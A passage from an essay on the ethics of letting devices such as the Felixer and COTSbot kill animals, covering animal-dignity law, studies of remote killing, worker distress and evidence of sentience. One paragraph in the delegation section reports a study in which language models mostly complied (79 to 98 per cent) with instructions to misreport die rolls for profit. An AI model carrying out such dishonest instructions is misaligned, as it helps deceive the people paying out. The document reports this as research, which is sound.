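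Martha Nussbaum holds that people do an animal an injustice when they wrongfully prevent it from living the kind of life characteristic of its species. A cat that dies young loses the chance to hunt, play and raise kittens, whether a person or a machine kills it. Her account therefore bears on whether to kill the cat and how much it suffers, but hardly at all on who or what does the killing.

### Animal dignity in Swiss law

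Animal dignity has been a constitutional principle in Switzerland since 1992 and a main purpose of the national animal welfare law since 2008, according to Bolliger's *Legal Protection of Animal Dignity in Switzerland* (2016). Bolliger describes the concept as unique in the world and says it gives animals moral value whether or not they are sentient.

Switzerland's *Animal Welfare Act* defines dignity as "the inherent worth of the animal that must be respected when dealing with it". Anyone who imposes a strain on an animal disregards its dignity unless overriding interests justify the strain. Strain includes pain, suffering, harm, anxiety, humiliation, major interference with the animal's appearance or abilities, and using it excessively as an instrument. An animal may not notice that someone is humiliating it or using it as an instrument, so the definition implies that an animal can be insulted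 without understanding the insult.

It also makes animal dignity much weaker than human dignity, which courts and philosophers often say no other interest can outweigh. According to the Federal Food Safety and Veterinary Office's *Dignity of the animal*, whether a strain is justified in a specific case is decided by weighing interests. A critic of the Felixer could argue that each cat is a specific case. The agency could answer that the whole programme is the case, and the definition does not settle who is right.

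Two further limits make the Swiss law a poor basis for opposing machine killing. Gerritsen (2013), in *Animal Welfare in Switzerland*, lists "No Protection of Life" among the legislation's shortcomings, so a quick and painless death may not count as a strain. The *Animal Welfare Act* also leaves matters covered by the Hunting Act to that law, which may matter more for wild animals. *Slaying the Swiss Unicorn of Animal Dignity* (2024) goes further and argues that the law undermines animal dignity by ensuring that people can use animals merely as a means. Critics who want more than a weighing of interests will therefore need a basis other than Swiss law.

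### The same cat, killed by a ranger or a device

In two imaginary cases, a bullet destroys a feral cat's brain and the cat feels nothing. A ranger fires the shot in the first case, and a device fires the same rifle from the same place in the second. In both, the cat is a target animal and killing it protects a threatened marsupial. (A real Felixer would take hours to kill the cat, which matters a great deal but would confuse the comparison.) Two more cases help to separate the possible differences.

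| Who or what fires | Who thinks about this cat | Who weighed the cats' interests beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive ranger | The ranger | An ethics committee |
| Distracted ranger | Nobody | An ethics committee |
| Device | Nobody | An ethics committee |
| Hunter paid for each dead cat | Nobody | Nobody |

A welfarist, who holds that only suffering, lost life and side effects count, sees no difference for the cat among the four cases, because it felt nothing and lost the same years in each. Any further wrong would have to leave the cat no worse off, and welfarists doubt that such wrongs exist. They still care which method an agency uses, since one may wound or kill more animals, or make the people involved more callous (discussed in the next section). Researchers could in principle measure all of these side effects.

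People who reject welfarism might say the difference lies in the act itself, because the ranger meant to kill this particular cat, while the person who armed the device meant to kill whichever cat came along. But it is hard to see why a cat would be better off, or more respected, because someone wanted that particular cat dead.

The lack of deliberation is a more promising reason to think that the device wrongs the cat. The attentive ranger watched the cat, considered whether it had to die and decided that it did. The distracted ranger recognised a cat, thought about his dinner and fired. If the victim is owed someone's thought about it as an individual, the distracted ranger wrongs the cat just as the device does. A rule that a person must confirm each kill ensures that somebody is present, but he may still confirm it without thinking about the animal.

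Still, even a distracted ranger might notice something and lower his rifle. Zając considers this chance of mercy the only valid argument in the debate that depends on dignity itself, but he does not think it justifies a ban. He cites General Ulysses Grant, who did not fire his artillery at Confederate soldiers fleeing across a bridge near the end of the American Civil War. Grant's men had to fight those soldiers over the following week. Sparing the cat would similarly harm marsupials, which had no say in the decision, because the cat would go on killing them.

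How much is lost by using a device instead of a ranger depends on why the ranger spares a cat. If she spares it because it is nursing, she prevents the slow deaths of its kittens, although a committee can get part of that benefit by switching devices off in the breeding season. If she spares two cats in every hundred on a whim, each cat has a small chance of surviving that a device would not give it, but the spared cats can go on killing marsupials. Someone who values mercy for its own sake can accept that harm, but a committee that kills cats only to protect the marsupials would find it hard to defend.

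The case of the paid hunter shows how much depends on the policy behind a killing. He kills the cat as painlessly as the others do, but nobody has asked whether it needed to die or whether a fence would have worked. Although he is human, his killing arguably shows the cat less regard than the device's does. Heyns could answer that both killings are wrong, the hunter's because nobody considered the cats in setting the policy, and the device's because no person considers this particular cat. But if a committee could correct only one of those failings, it should correct the policy, because a careless policy can kill many cats needlessly.

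The comparison also assumed identical deaths, but real methods kill differently. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* suggests that precise weapons that kill people at once might offend dignity less than imprecise ones that leave them to die slowly. With cats, the machine is the method that kills slowly. Someone who objects to the Felixer as disrespectful may therefore have a better case against its poison than against its sensors.

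### A ban on machine killing, or a duty to consider the animals

The objection could support either of two conclusions. The strong one is that people may never let a machine kill an animal without human confirmation, however good the results. The weak one is that they may do so only if someone has genuinely considered the interests of the animals that will die.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes how advocates of a total ban have struggled to find a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity. Critics who want to ban selective devices but keep snap traps legal would need a similar property. The lack of a human decision about each death doesn't qualify, because traps and poison baits also kill without one. Selection by software distinguishes the newer devices, but a critic must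 explain why killing a cat because a program classified its image shows less respect than killing a rat because its weight tripped a plate.

A critic can avoid this problem by calling for a ban on the traps as well. The view that a killer must grasp what the victim loses would support such a ban if the device counts as the killer. Regan's view may also rule out the Felixer, but his objection would be to the killing itself, so having a human confirm each kill would not satisfy him.

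The weak conclusion has broader support. Korsgaard's view requires people to count the animal's good, and the Swiss definition requires overriding interests to justify any strain. A welfarist can accept the same duty as a precaution, since agencies that never think about the animals are likely to cause more suffering. Heyns's requirement also supports the weak conclusion if people apply it to animals and accept deliberation about a programme as sufficient. He might not accept that, because he objects to deciding in advance, but his comparison with the death penalty is weaker for cats. A judge has to weigh guilt, motive and remorse, which differ between defendants. A cat has none of these. There are fewer facts that might save it, such as an owner, a litter or a territory far from the marsupials, and a committee can foresee most of them.

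The duty is still more than a formality. A committee that discusses only error rates and marsupials has not considered the cats' interests, because it does not count the death of a correctly identified cat as a loss. The members would have to discuss what the cats stand to lose, how they will die, what will happen to their kittens and whether killing fewer would be enough. They would also have to review the programme later, because if the marsupials recover and nobody reviews it, the device will go on killing cats for a reason that no longer exists.

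## What delegated killing does to people

A device that does the cats no wrong might still harm the people who use it. Critics make two claims. The first is that people kill more readily when they are at a distance from the animal. The second is that handing killing over to a machine worsens people's character, making them less reluctant to kill and less able to do it well. Researchers can test the first claim in an afternoon, but to test the second they would have to follow people for years, and none of the experiments below did that.

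### Ladybirds nearby and far away

In 2017 the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues told 317 American students that they were testing a machine that killed insects. Each student received ten ladybirds in clear capsules, with instructions to kill at least two and as many more as they liked, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. Some students sat two feet from the machine. The others operated it from another room over a video link. The researchers told half of this remote group that the machine was in the same building, and the other half that it was across the country. The machine was fake, and no ladybirds died.

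Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than those who killed remotely. Among the remote students, believing the machine was in another state made no significant difference. Rutchick's team concluded that psychological remoteness matters more than physical distance. If so, a ranger watching a screen in a hut beside the reserve is as psychologically remote as one in a distant city.

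In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (2026), Katz, McManus and colleagues, including Rutchick, repeated the experiment without the cross-country group and analysed results from 205 students. Those beside the machine killed an average of 4.37 ladybirds beyond the required two, and those in another room killed 4.96. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.19). The data are compatible with remote students killing anything from slightly fewer ladybirds to about 1.5 more, on average, than those beside the machine. The remote students felt less bad about the killing, averaging 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative emotion, compared with 5.91 for those beside the machine. The original experiment had found a clear difference in killing but not in feelings.

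The evidence that distance makes people kill more is thin. Katz and colleagues point out that people tended to kill more at a distance in both experiments, and their statistical model suggests that remote students killed more because they felt less bad. But the students reported their feelings afterwards, and those who had killed many ladybirds may have played down how bad they felt.

Every student in both experiments operated the switch, so the experiments also tested distance without delegation. The students were like a ranger who watches live video and presses a button to release the gel. If a screen does weaken reluctance to kill, it weakens the safeguard that many critics of selective devices want, which is a person at a desk confirming each kill. Neither experiment tested a single decision that may kill many cats, such as a ranger's decision to arm a Felixer and leave.

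### Killing that gets easier

Martens and Kosloff (2012), in *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, tested whether people kill more once they have started. Jarrett (2012) reports in *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)* that fifty students each had two 12-second rounds to feed woodlice into a fake killing machine adapted from a coffee grinder. Those who believed the killing was real put in an average of 4.6 woodlice in the first round and 5.4 in the second. Those who knew it was a simulation put in about 5.5 both times, so practice alone does not explain the increase.

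Martens and Kosloff suggest that people become desensitised, and that they kill again partly to justify having killed before. Another possibility is that the students who thought they were killing simply lost their initial reluctance, since they began more slowly than the others and had caught up by the second round. Two rounds are too few to show whether the killing would have kept increasing.

This result is more worrying for people who kill repeatedly than for people who delegate. A ranger who approves 40 kills on a screen acts repeatedly and from a distance, while one who arms a device acts fewer times. The language an agency uses may also matter. Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, notes that earlier research found violence more acceptable to people who had dehumanised the victim, but he doubts that it established cause and effect. An agency that writes "pest"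 on every form might make its staff more willing to kill by either method, but that is only a guess.

### Vague instructions to a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied delegation in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, though in a dice game. They paid participants according to the numbers reported for ten die rolls, so anyone could earn more by lying. Some participants reported their own rolls, and others had a machine do it. In the first study, which had 597 participants, people behaved very differently depending on how they instructed the machine.

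| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, which let people choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same figures. Köbis and his co-authors think people avoid lying partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without asking for one.

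The researchers found no clear evidence that participants writing instructions in ordinary language asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. But many human agents refused to cheat even though they would have earned more by complying, while the four language models tested, all since superseded, mostly complied. One model complied with 79 per cent of requests for full cheating and the other three with 98 per cent.

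A Felixer's fixed settings are more like written rules than the dial. A drone told to "reduce goat numbers" would be more like the dial, because its owner could get a ruthless result without having asked for one. The agents' behaviour also suggests that replacing contractors with devices removes a safeguard, since a contractor can refuse an order to go on shooting while the females are nursing. The comparison is limited because the participants profited by cheating, whereas a ranger gains nothing from killing an extra quoll. The temptation would be more similar if an agency paid contractors for each animal their machines killed.

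### What the experiments leave open

None of these studies observed anyone who controls wildlife for a living. The students had no good reason to kill a third ladybird, so each extra death was a sign of weaker restraint. A ranger has a reason to kill every feral cat that passes, so if she kills more readily, she may only be doing her job. An agency should worry about staff who fire at a doubtful target or renew a programme that no longer helps the marsupials, but nobody measured either behaviour. The experiments also lasted minutes and involved insects, so they cannot show that anyone became a crueller person.

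Military drone crews are a closer comparison for professionals who kill at a distance. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* cites an American study in which 4 per cent of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Estimates for veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan were between 12 and 17 per cent, but those veterans had also been in danger, so the difference cannot be attributed to distance alone. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), which draws on long contact with French drone crews, calls it a myth that physical distance makes them indifferent and killing easier. Katz and colleagues suggest that an operator may come to see an enemy differently after watching his daily routine for a long time. A ranger who goes through months of photographs from a Felixer in camera-only mode might likewise come to recognise particular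 cats.

### Harm to people who kill animals

Killing animals can also distress the people who do it, which is a reason to give the work to a machine. *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment* (Slade and Alleyne, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that slaughterhouse workers generally had more depression and anxiety than comparison groups. In *Slaughtering for a living* (Victor and Barnard, 2016), 13 slaughter-floor workers and two managers in South Africa described their experiences. The workers recalled shock and guilt after their first kill, and some had recurring nightmares. Some later became emotionally detached, drank or turned violent.

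It is hard to tell how much of this harm comes from killing. In one American study in the review, 48 per cent of women working in poultry processing had symptoms of depression, compared with 20 per cent of other working women. But a machine makes the fatal cut in most large poultry plants, so many of these women probably did not kill any birds. A Brazilian study found the most depression and anxiety among workers who cut up the meat, while an American one found more distress on the kill floor. Slaughterhouse work is also cold, noisy, monotonous and dangerous. Slade and Alleyne add that people who already have mental health problems may take these jobs because they have few other options, and conclude that the research cannot show what causes the harm. If the harm comes from working on the production line, automating the killing will not help much.

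People who cull livestock during disease outbreaks report even more distress. *Traumatic Stress of Frontline Workers in Culling Livestock Animals in South Korea* (Park, Chun and Joo, 2020) reports an online survey of 200 people, mostly local officials and government vets, in which 74.5 per cent scored above the cut-off for possible PTSD. The researchers had no scores from before the culls, and people upset by the work may have been more willing to answer. An earlier survey of 406 South Korean officials put only 34.5 per cent in a high-risk group. In Japan, 11.5 per cent of workers still had post-traumatic stress about two years after a mass cull in 2010. The percentage depends on whom researchers ask, when and how, but even the lowest of these figures is more than one in ten.

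Park and colleagues also found that people who cared more about animals had more symptoms, although the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation). The number of culls a person had taken part in made no significant difference. The survey therefore gives no sign that people harden or get steadily worse with experience. However, those who found their first cull unbearable may have refused to do another.

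These culls killed whole farms of mostly healthy animals under severe time pressure, which is very different from shooting an occasional cat. The Swedish hunters in *From Catastrophe to Hope* (Gröndal, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) are a closer match. They helped eradicate an outbreak of African swine fever, partly by culling every wild boar inside a fenced area. In group discussions, 20 of them described hunting as a way of caring for the land, and some were proud of their part in ending the outbreak. But the cull felt like slaughter to them. They planned their shots less carefully than usual, and found it especially hard to kill boar in traps. A machine might have spared them that part, but it would also have taken away work that helped them cope with a local disaster.

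Better management may prevent some of the harm without a machine. In *Euthanizing wildlife*, von Dietze and Gardner (2014) interviewed people, mainly researchers, who put animals down. They concluded that training and how someone reaches the decision to kill can significantly affect how comfortable people are with the task. They also warned against treating these people's experiences as an illness. An agency that buys a Felixer to protect its staff should first find out whether they are distressed, and whether they object to killing cats at all or only to killing them for poor reasons.

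A machine offers less protection to other people who care about the animals. *The Impact of Lethal, Enforcement-Centred Cat Management on Human Wellbeing* describes people who looked after stray cats at the Port of Newcastle in Australia until a cull they had not been told about. Nearly a year later they still felt its effects, including nightmares and weight loss. A Felixer might have spared them the sight of what they called a bloodbath, but they would still have lost the cats without warning.

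### The argument from virtue

Someone who wants people to go on killing in person can argue that it keeps them good at it, morally as well as technically. A good ranger kills reluctantly and well. She waits for a clear shot, looks for signs of a litter and follows an animal she has wounded, and she remains able to do these things because she keeps doing them. If she only arms machines, she will lose the skill. She will also lose the regular reminder that the work costs animals their lives, and with it some of her reluctance. The agency may then have nobody who feels strongly enough to ask for the killing to stop. (That automation may entrench killing by making it cheap is a separate worry.)

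The evidence on skill gives this argument some support. British deer stalkers who practised every week hit far more often than those who practised less than once a year. An agency that has given up shooting may have nobody who can finish off an animal that a device has wounded. But staff can practise on a target range without killing anything.

The claim about reluctance is harder to defend, because repeated killing may also harden people. The students with the woodlice seem to have lost their reluctance in less than half a minute, and some of the South African slaughtermen coped by becoming detached. A defender can reply that a stalker who shoots ten deer a year and thinks about each one is different from a man on a production line. The Swedish hunters, who sharply distinguished hunting from culling, would probably agree. But on that view, virtue depends on killing few animals and having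 time to think, which a ranger who had to confirm hundreds of kills could not do.

The argument also risks implying that the ranger owes the animal her distress, which does the cat no good. If people did owe animals distress, an agency ought to assign the killing to whoever would find it most painful, which the Korean survey suggests would often be the staff who care most about animals. Hardly anyone would accept that. People may owe a cat some consideration before they kill it, but a committee can give it that without anyone being traumatised.

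Distress can still be useful, because someone who feels it has noticed the harm the killing does. The people who most need to notice that harm are those who decide whether a programme continues, and they may never see an animal die, even when rangers do all the shooting. An agency that takes the virtue argument seriously could require these officials to spend a night with the trappers or look through a Felixer's photographs before they renew a programme's approval. That would address the argument better than having a ranger press a button to confirm each cat.

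### The internet hunting bans

American legislators faced a related question in 2005, when a Texan named John Lockwood let customers shoot animals over the internet. *Internet Hunting* (2005), an analysis by non-partisan staff of the Michigan House of Representatives, describes his website, Live-Shot.com. Lockwood had mounted a rifle and a video camera on a stand at a fenced 300-acre ranch near San Antonio. A customer at a home computer could watch the animals, aim the rifle and fire it by clicking the mouse.

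In the first hunt, in January 2005, a man 45 miles away shot a wild hog, and Lockwood, at the ranch, killed it with two more shots. The second customer was a quadriplegic man from Indiana who had once enjoyed hunting. Over two days he got three clear shots at a fallow deer but killed nothing.

By June 2005, 14 states and the US Congress had moved to prohibit internet hunting, and Virginia had recently passed a law against it. Louisiana later became the 22nd state with a ban, according to Live Science's *States Ban Hunting of Live Animals over the Internet*. After Texas also banned it, Lockwood's website told customers that they had to come to the ranch, where they could still use his system if they needed help to shoot.

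Hunters and animal welfare groups both supported the bans. According to the Michigan analysis, hunters said the challenge lies in tracking an animal and understanding the terrain, while the internet customer only kills. Critics compared the practice to a video game, in which the player avoids blood, wounding and tracking. A Humane Society official said there was no sport in shooting an animal while lying in bed in "camouflage pajamas".

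In *NY Enacts Anti-Internet Hunting Law*, the law professor Eric Goldman found the reasons for banning internet hunting inconsistent, because states with bans still let people shoot animals in person on game farms. He thought internet hunting served a useful purpose by giving disabled people a chance to hunt. He dismissed the safety argument because someone at Lockwood's ranch watched the gun and could override the customer, which he considered safer than sending thousands of armed hunters into the woods.

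Live-Shot had the human control that critics of autonomous weapons ask for. A person chose each animal, aimed at it and fired, and another person stood by who could stop the shot or finish off a wounded animal. Legislators banned it anyway because they objected to the hunter's absence from the place where the animal died. More control over the trigger would not have resolved that objection. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Hunting Issues*, Delaware and Illinois prohibit services that let "a person not physically present" at the hunt site control a weapon remotely.

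The bans are therefore a poor precedent for requiring a person to confirm each kill by a Felixer. A ranger who approved each kill from her office would be doing roughly what Lockwood's customers did. Read literally, a law like the one in Illinois might cover her, because she controls the device remotely, but not a device that fires by itself. A court's reading of the law, and any exemption for wildlife agencies, would depend on the full statute, so an American agency should check it before adding a remote button.

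Most of the reasons for the bans concern recreation. A sport hunter kills partly for the experience, so it makes sense to ask whether he has earned the animal through effort and skill, and whether he enjoys the killing too much. But nobody expects a ranger who kills cats to protect marsupials, or a householder who sets snap traps for rats, to stalk the animals or give them a sporting chance. Chasing the cats would only frighten them.

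The complaint about wounding applies to pest control. Lockwood's first customer failed to kill the hog cleanly, and only a person at the ranch could finish it off. The complaint about enjoyment could apply too if a short-staffed agency let volunteers approve kills from home through an app. A human would then confirm every death, but some volunteers might take part for enjoyment, as Lockwood's customers did.

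## How species and numbers change the answer

Many people would be appalled if volunteers shot cats through an app but would not mind if the targets were mosquitoes. One possible justification is that oversight should increase with sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A person would then confirm each decision to kill a mammal, while machines could kill insects or starfish with hardly any supervision. This proposal depends on how good the evidence of sentience is for each kind of animal, and on whether stronger evidence is a reason to require more confirmation.

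### How researchers assess sentience

Nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly, so researchers look for signs in its nervous system and behaviour. A team at the London School of Economics advised the British government on whether its animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. For *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) judged more than 300 studies against eight criteria:

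1. The animal has nociceptors, nerve cells that detect damage.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different sources.
3. Its nociceptors connect to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics change how it responds to harm.
5. It balances a threat against a possible reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly when injured or threatened.
7. It learns to associate one event with another.
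8. It behaves as if it values painkillers when injured.

The team stated how confident it was that each group of animals met each criterion. High confidence on three criteria counts as substantial evidence of sentience, five as strong evidence, and seven as very strong evidence.

No single criterion is conclusive, and some are more informative than others. In her foreword to the review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton finds the eighth criterion convincing in its own right, but thinks an animal could do some simple learning without being sentient. She also wonders whether an animal that meets one of the two criteria about painkillers is likely to meet the other. If so, meeting both is weaker evidence than meeting two unrelated criteria.

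Simple mechanisms can also produce behaviour that looks like a sign of sentience. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) discusses a tiny worm that crosses a drying surface to reach an attractive smell only when it is hungry enough. A single connection between two nerve cells probably explains this apparent trade-off between threat and reward, because hunger dampens the worm's ability to detect the threat. The evidence from bumblebees is more persuasive. They choose between heated feeders according to how hot and how sweet they expect each one to be, so they seem to compare the options in advance.

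The grades measure the strength of the evidence, not how much an animal feels, and they depend on how much research people have done. Cuttlefish met four criteria in 2021 but six in an update, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026). Octopuses fell from seven to six. The nautilus, which few people have studied, met one both times. The team was not confident in either review that any group had failed a criterion.

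### From mammals to starfish

More than 200 scientists signed *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), which states that there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. The signatures are evidence of expert opinion, and other scientists disagree, especially about fish. Birch considers the evidence for fish strong, but Faunalytics' *Do Fish Feel Pain?* summarises a review of an unsettled scientific dispute.

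An octopus given a painful injection scrapes at the spot with its beak. It later avoids the chamber where it felt the pain and comes to prefer one where a local anaesthetic relieved it. Hermit crabs given an electric shock are more likely to leave a poor shell than a good one. A 2021 review found that true crabs met five of its eight criteria for sentience, which it counted as strong evidence. In 2022 Britain passed a law recognising octopuses and crabs as sentient.

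Scientists' estimates of the capacity to feel pain have risen most for insects. Birch quotes entomologists who wrote in 1984 that they knew of no insect that limped after a leg injury, and who had watched a locust keep eating while a mantis ate it. Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness* points out that such examples are selective, since male mantises often fight hard to avoid being eaten by their mates. By 2022, reviewers using the eight criteria found that flies and cockroaches met six, according to The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*. Bees, wasps and ants met four, crickets three and beetles two, according to the Chittka Lab, whose members took part in the review.

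Two newer studies fill some of the gaps. For *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, researchers touched one antenna of each cricket with a hot probe, touched it with an unheated probe, or left it alone. The people scoring the behaviour did not know which treatment a cricket had received. Crickets groomed the heated antenna more often and for longer. Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year* reports that the probe was at 65°C and the team tested 80 crickets. According to ScienceAlert, crickets now meet five criteria by the researchers' own count, which is not an independent grading.

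Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, injured black garden ants by cutting off or burning one foot, and later warmed them on a hot plate. Four days after the injury, ants with an amputated foot sped up at 36°C and uninjured ants at 38°C. In people, a lowered threshold like this can be a sign of lasting pain after nerve damage. Burned ants sped up only at 40°C, but they began to spend more time moving at a lower temperature than uninjured ants did. In a separate test, 13 of 30 burned ants limped soon after the injury, compared with one of 30 uninjured ants. A burned foot may simply work badly. Vorjans and her co-authors do not claim to have proved that ants feel pain.

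Starfish have nerves but no brain. Birch lists them neither among the animals that deserve precautions nor among those that researchers should investigate first, and the New York Declaration does not name them either. They are therefore the best available example of an animal with little evidence of sentience, although nobody has shown that they feel nothing.

### Precaution without certainty

Birch's framework is for people who have to act before scientists agree. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to design precautions. He includes all adult vertebrates, octopuses, most crabs and lobsters, and adult insects. He uses "investigation priority" for animals such as insect larvae, spiders and snails, for which the evidence is still too thin but more research could plausibly change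 that.

Calling an animal a candidate obliges people to ask which precautions are proportionate to the risk of causing suffering, but it does not settle how they should treat the animal. Birch proposes four tests for a precaution. It must be ethically permissible in principle, and it must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or by as much as any permissible option can. It should also impose no more burden or harm than that reduction requires, and it should be consistent with how people treat comparable risks. He wants scientists to judge the evidence and panels of ordinary citizens to judge proportionality, because how much risk is acceptable is a question of values.

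These tests are useful for machines that shoot insects. Engineers have built devices that track flying mosquitoes and kill them with a laser. At five seconds per shot, a person would need about 1,400 hours to confirm a million kills. This would not help a correctly identified mosquito, which would die in the same way. Confirmation would therefore fail the second test as a precaution against suffering, but a requirement that the beam kill at once might pass it.

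Consistency between the rules for machines and pesticides also matters, because pesticides already kill insects in vast numbers, often slowly. Birch cites an estimate that about 100 trillion insects live on insecticide-treated land in the United States at any one time, and says that hardly anyone considers which pesticides are more humane. A regulator who imposed strict welfare rules on lasers and none on sprays might push farmers towards the crueller method.

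### The starfish robot and the proposal

People have blamed outbreaks of coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish for destroying up to 40 per cent of the coral cover on the Great Barrier Reef. Guarino's *Starfish Hunter-Killer Robot Aims to Restore Balance to the Great Barrier Reef* describes COTSbot, an underwater robot that Queensland University of Technology built to kill the starfish. It uses software to recognise them and injects them with bile salts. It could give 200 injections in eight hours, and human divers would follow to deal with the starfish it missed.

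COTSbot could send pictures of possible starfish to a person for confirmation, and its developers planned a final trial in which people would verify every target before the robot injected it. If oversight rose with sentience, COTSbot would need less of it than almost any other device, but such a trial makes sense whatever a starfish feels, because it tests whether the software can recognise one. If people checked 200 proposed targets, which the robot could produce in a day, and found no mistakes, the rule of three would put the true share of wrong targets below about 1.5 per cent, provided the checks were independent.

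Confirmation was also practical for COTSbot because the robot worked slowly. A person would have nearly two and a half minutes to confirm each injection if the robot gave 200 in eight hours. Nobody could confirm each shot of a laser firing at a swarm of mosquitoes. So the animals with the least evidence of sentience may be among those whose killing is easiest to confirm one by one.

Human confirmation mainly protects animals that the machine has misidentified, but sentience matters just as much in the animals it is meant to kill. If octopuses feel pain, killing them slowly wrongs every octopus the machine hits, even if a person confirms each one. Strong evidence of sentience is therefore a good reason to demand a quick death and a good justification for the programme. It supports requiring confirmation only where a person could prevent suffering that the machine would otherwise cause, for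 example by noticing dependent young.

Tying oversight to the grades would also give less protection to animals that few people have studied. Cuttlefish would have earned more protection between 2021 and 2026 because people studied them, while the nautilus, which went unstudied, would have gained none. A company that sold machines for killing a little-studied animal would therefore have a reason to discourage research. For farming, Birch proposes making companies that want to farm such animals pay for the missing research, and a regulator could ask the same of a company that wanted to sell a robot for killing snails.

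A weaker version of the proposal avoids these objections. If two devices are equally likely to hit the wrong animal, a mistake that makes a mammal suffer is probably worse than one that injures a starfish, so a committee can reasonably spend more to prevent it. Sentience is then one factor in how much a possible mistake matters, along with its likelihood and whatever else is at stake.

### A hundred mammals or a million insects

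A machine that kills insects may kill so many that even a small chance of sentience seems to matter a great deal. One way to take account of this is to multiply:

concern = number of animals × probability that they are sentient × weight of each animal

The weight is how much one animal's suffering counts if it is sentient, on a scale where 1 is the most an individual can count. Suppose one programme kills 100 mammals, each with a 0.95 probability of being sentient and a weight of 0.5, and another kills a million insects, each with a 0.1 probability of being sentient and a weight of 0.001. These probabilities and weights are invented.

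- Mammals: 100 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5 units of concern
- Insects: 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 100 units of concern

On these figures the insects matter about twice as much. But if each insect's weight is 0.0001 instead of 0.001, they come to 10 units and the mammals matter nearly five times as much. At a weight of 0.01, the insects come to 1,000 units. No experiment could establish which of these weights is right, so a committee cannot use the calculation to decide which programme needs more attention. The calculation also treats every death as equally bad. If the insects die instantly and the mammals are ill for hours, the comparison is misleading even if the other figures are correct.

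The total of 100 units averages two very different outcomes. If one mosquito is sentient, the others of its species almost certainly are too, so on the assumed figures killing the insects has a 90 per cent chance of causing no suffering and a 10 per cent chance of causing 1,000 units. Killing the mammals has a 95 per cent chance of causing 50 units. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst outcome will protect the insects, while someone who most wants to be sure of preventing some suffering will protect the mammals. In a commentary on Birch's book, Zuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between competing forms of risk aversion, because they lead to different policies.

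Many people also object to letting tiny probabilities dominate a decision when the numbers are large enough. If bacteria had a one in a million chance of being sentient and a weight of one in a million, a hundred trillion of them, roughly as many as live in two or three people, would come to 100 units. Killing them would then be about twice as bad as killing the 100 mammals, which hardly anyone would accept. Birch avoids this result by requiring evidence before precautions, and he regards sentience in single-celled organisms as speculation. The drawback of any such threshold is that a small change in the evidence can move an animal from no protection to a good deal of it.

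Another objection is that small harms may not add up to a large one. Someone can think that one dog's day of agony is worse than a moment's discomfort for any number of ants. The formula rules this view out, because enough ants will always outweigh the dog.

A committee should still consider numbers. Anyone who thinks a mosquito's death matters should think that two deaths matter more than one. Numbers are most useful for comparing methods of killing the same species, because the probability of sentience and the weight are then the same for both methods and cancel out. If a laser protects a village by killing 50,000 mosquitoes and a spray would have to kill 500,000, the laser causes a tenth of the concern, provided it kills no more painfully. This holds whether the probability of sentience is 0.5 or 0.001. Birch likewise accepts calculations of costs and benefits as information for a citizens'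 panel, but does not want them to settle conflicts of values.

### Reasons for control that do not depend on sentience

A feral cat and a pet cat are equally sentient, but killing the pet by mistake also wrongs its owner. This is a reason to control a device more strictly where pets may wander past it, even if it kills painlessly.

Wrong kills also matter more when a species is rare. Ten from a population of 100,000 make almost no difference to its survival, while ten from a population of 50 remove a fifth of it. So a robot that kills crown-of-thorns starfish should have to meet a stricter standard on a reef where a rare species looks like them, even if neither animal feels anything.

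Ecological effects can make even correct kills a mistake. An insect laser that also hits bees could reduce pollination, and its owner might not notice until the harvest. Guarino reports that fertiliser washing off farmland probably feeds young crown-of-thorns starfish, which would help explain why there are so many. If that is right, robots may have to keep killing adults for as long as the fertiliser reaches the sea. Someone has to monitor the coral and the water to detect this problem, because a person who verified each starfish would find that every target was correct.

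Danger to people also depends little on which animal a device kills. A laser may injure someone's eyes whether its target is a mosquito or a rat, and a robot carrying a needle could hurt a diver. A regulator may therefore need to keep people away from the device, or have someone watch it, even if nobody cares about the animals.

### What the evidence implies for each group

The numbers in this table are rough guides to scale. The last two columns assume that the agency has a good reason to kill the target animals and that the device poses no danger to people. A device that did endanger people would need separate controls.

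| Group | Evidence of sentience | Typical numbers | Cost of a wrong kill | Approving individual kills | Approving the whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | Strong; few scientists doubt it | Tens to thousands in a cull | High, especially for pets, rare species and mothers with young | Worth considering where a person can see something the device would miss | Demand a quick death and an error limit for each vulnerable species |
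| Birds | Strong | Tens to thousands in a cull; billions a year in slaughter | High, especially for rare species and parents with chicks | As for mammals, but hard with fast-moving flocks | As for mammals, with a pause in the nesting season |
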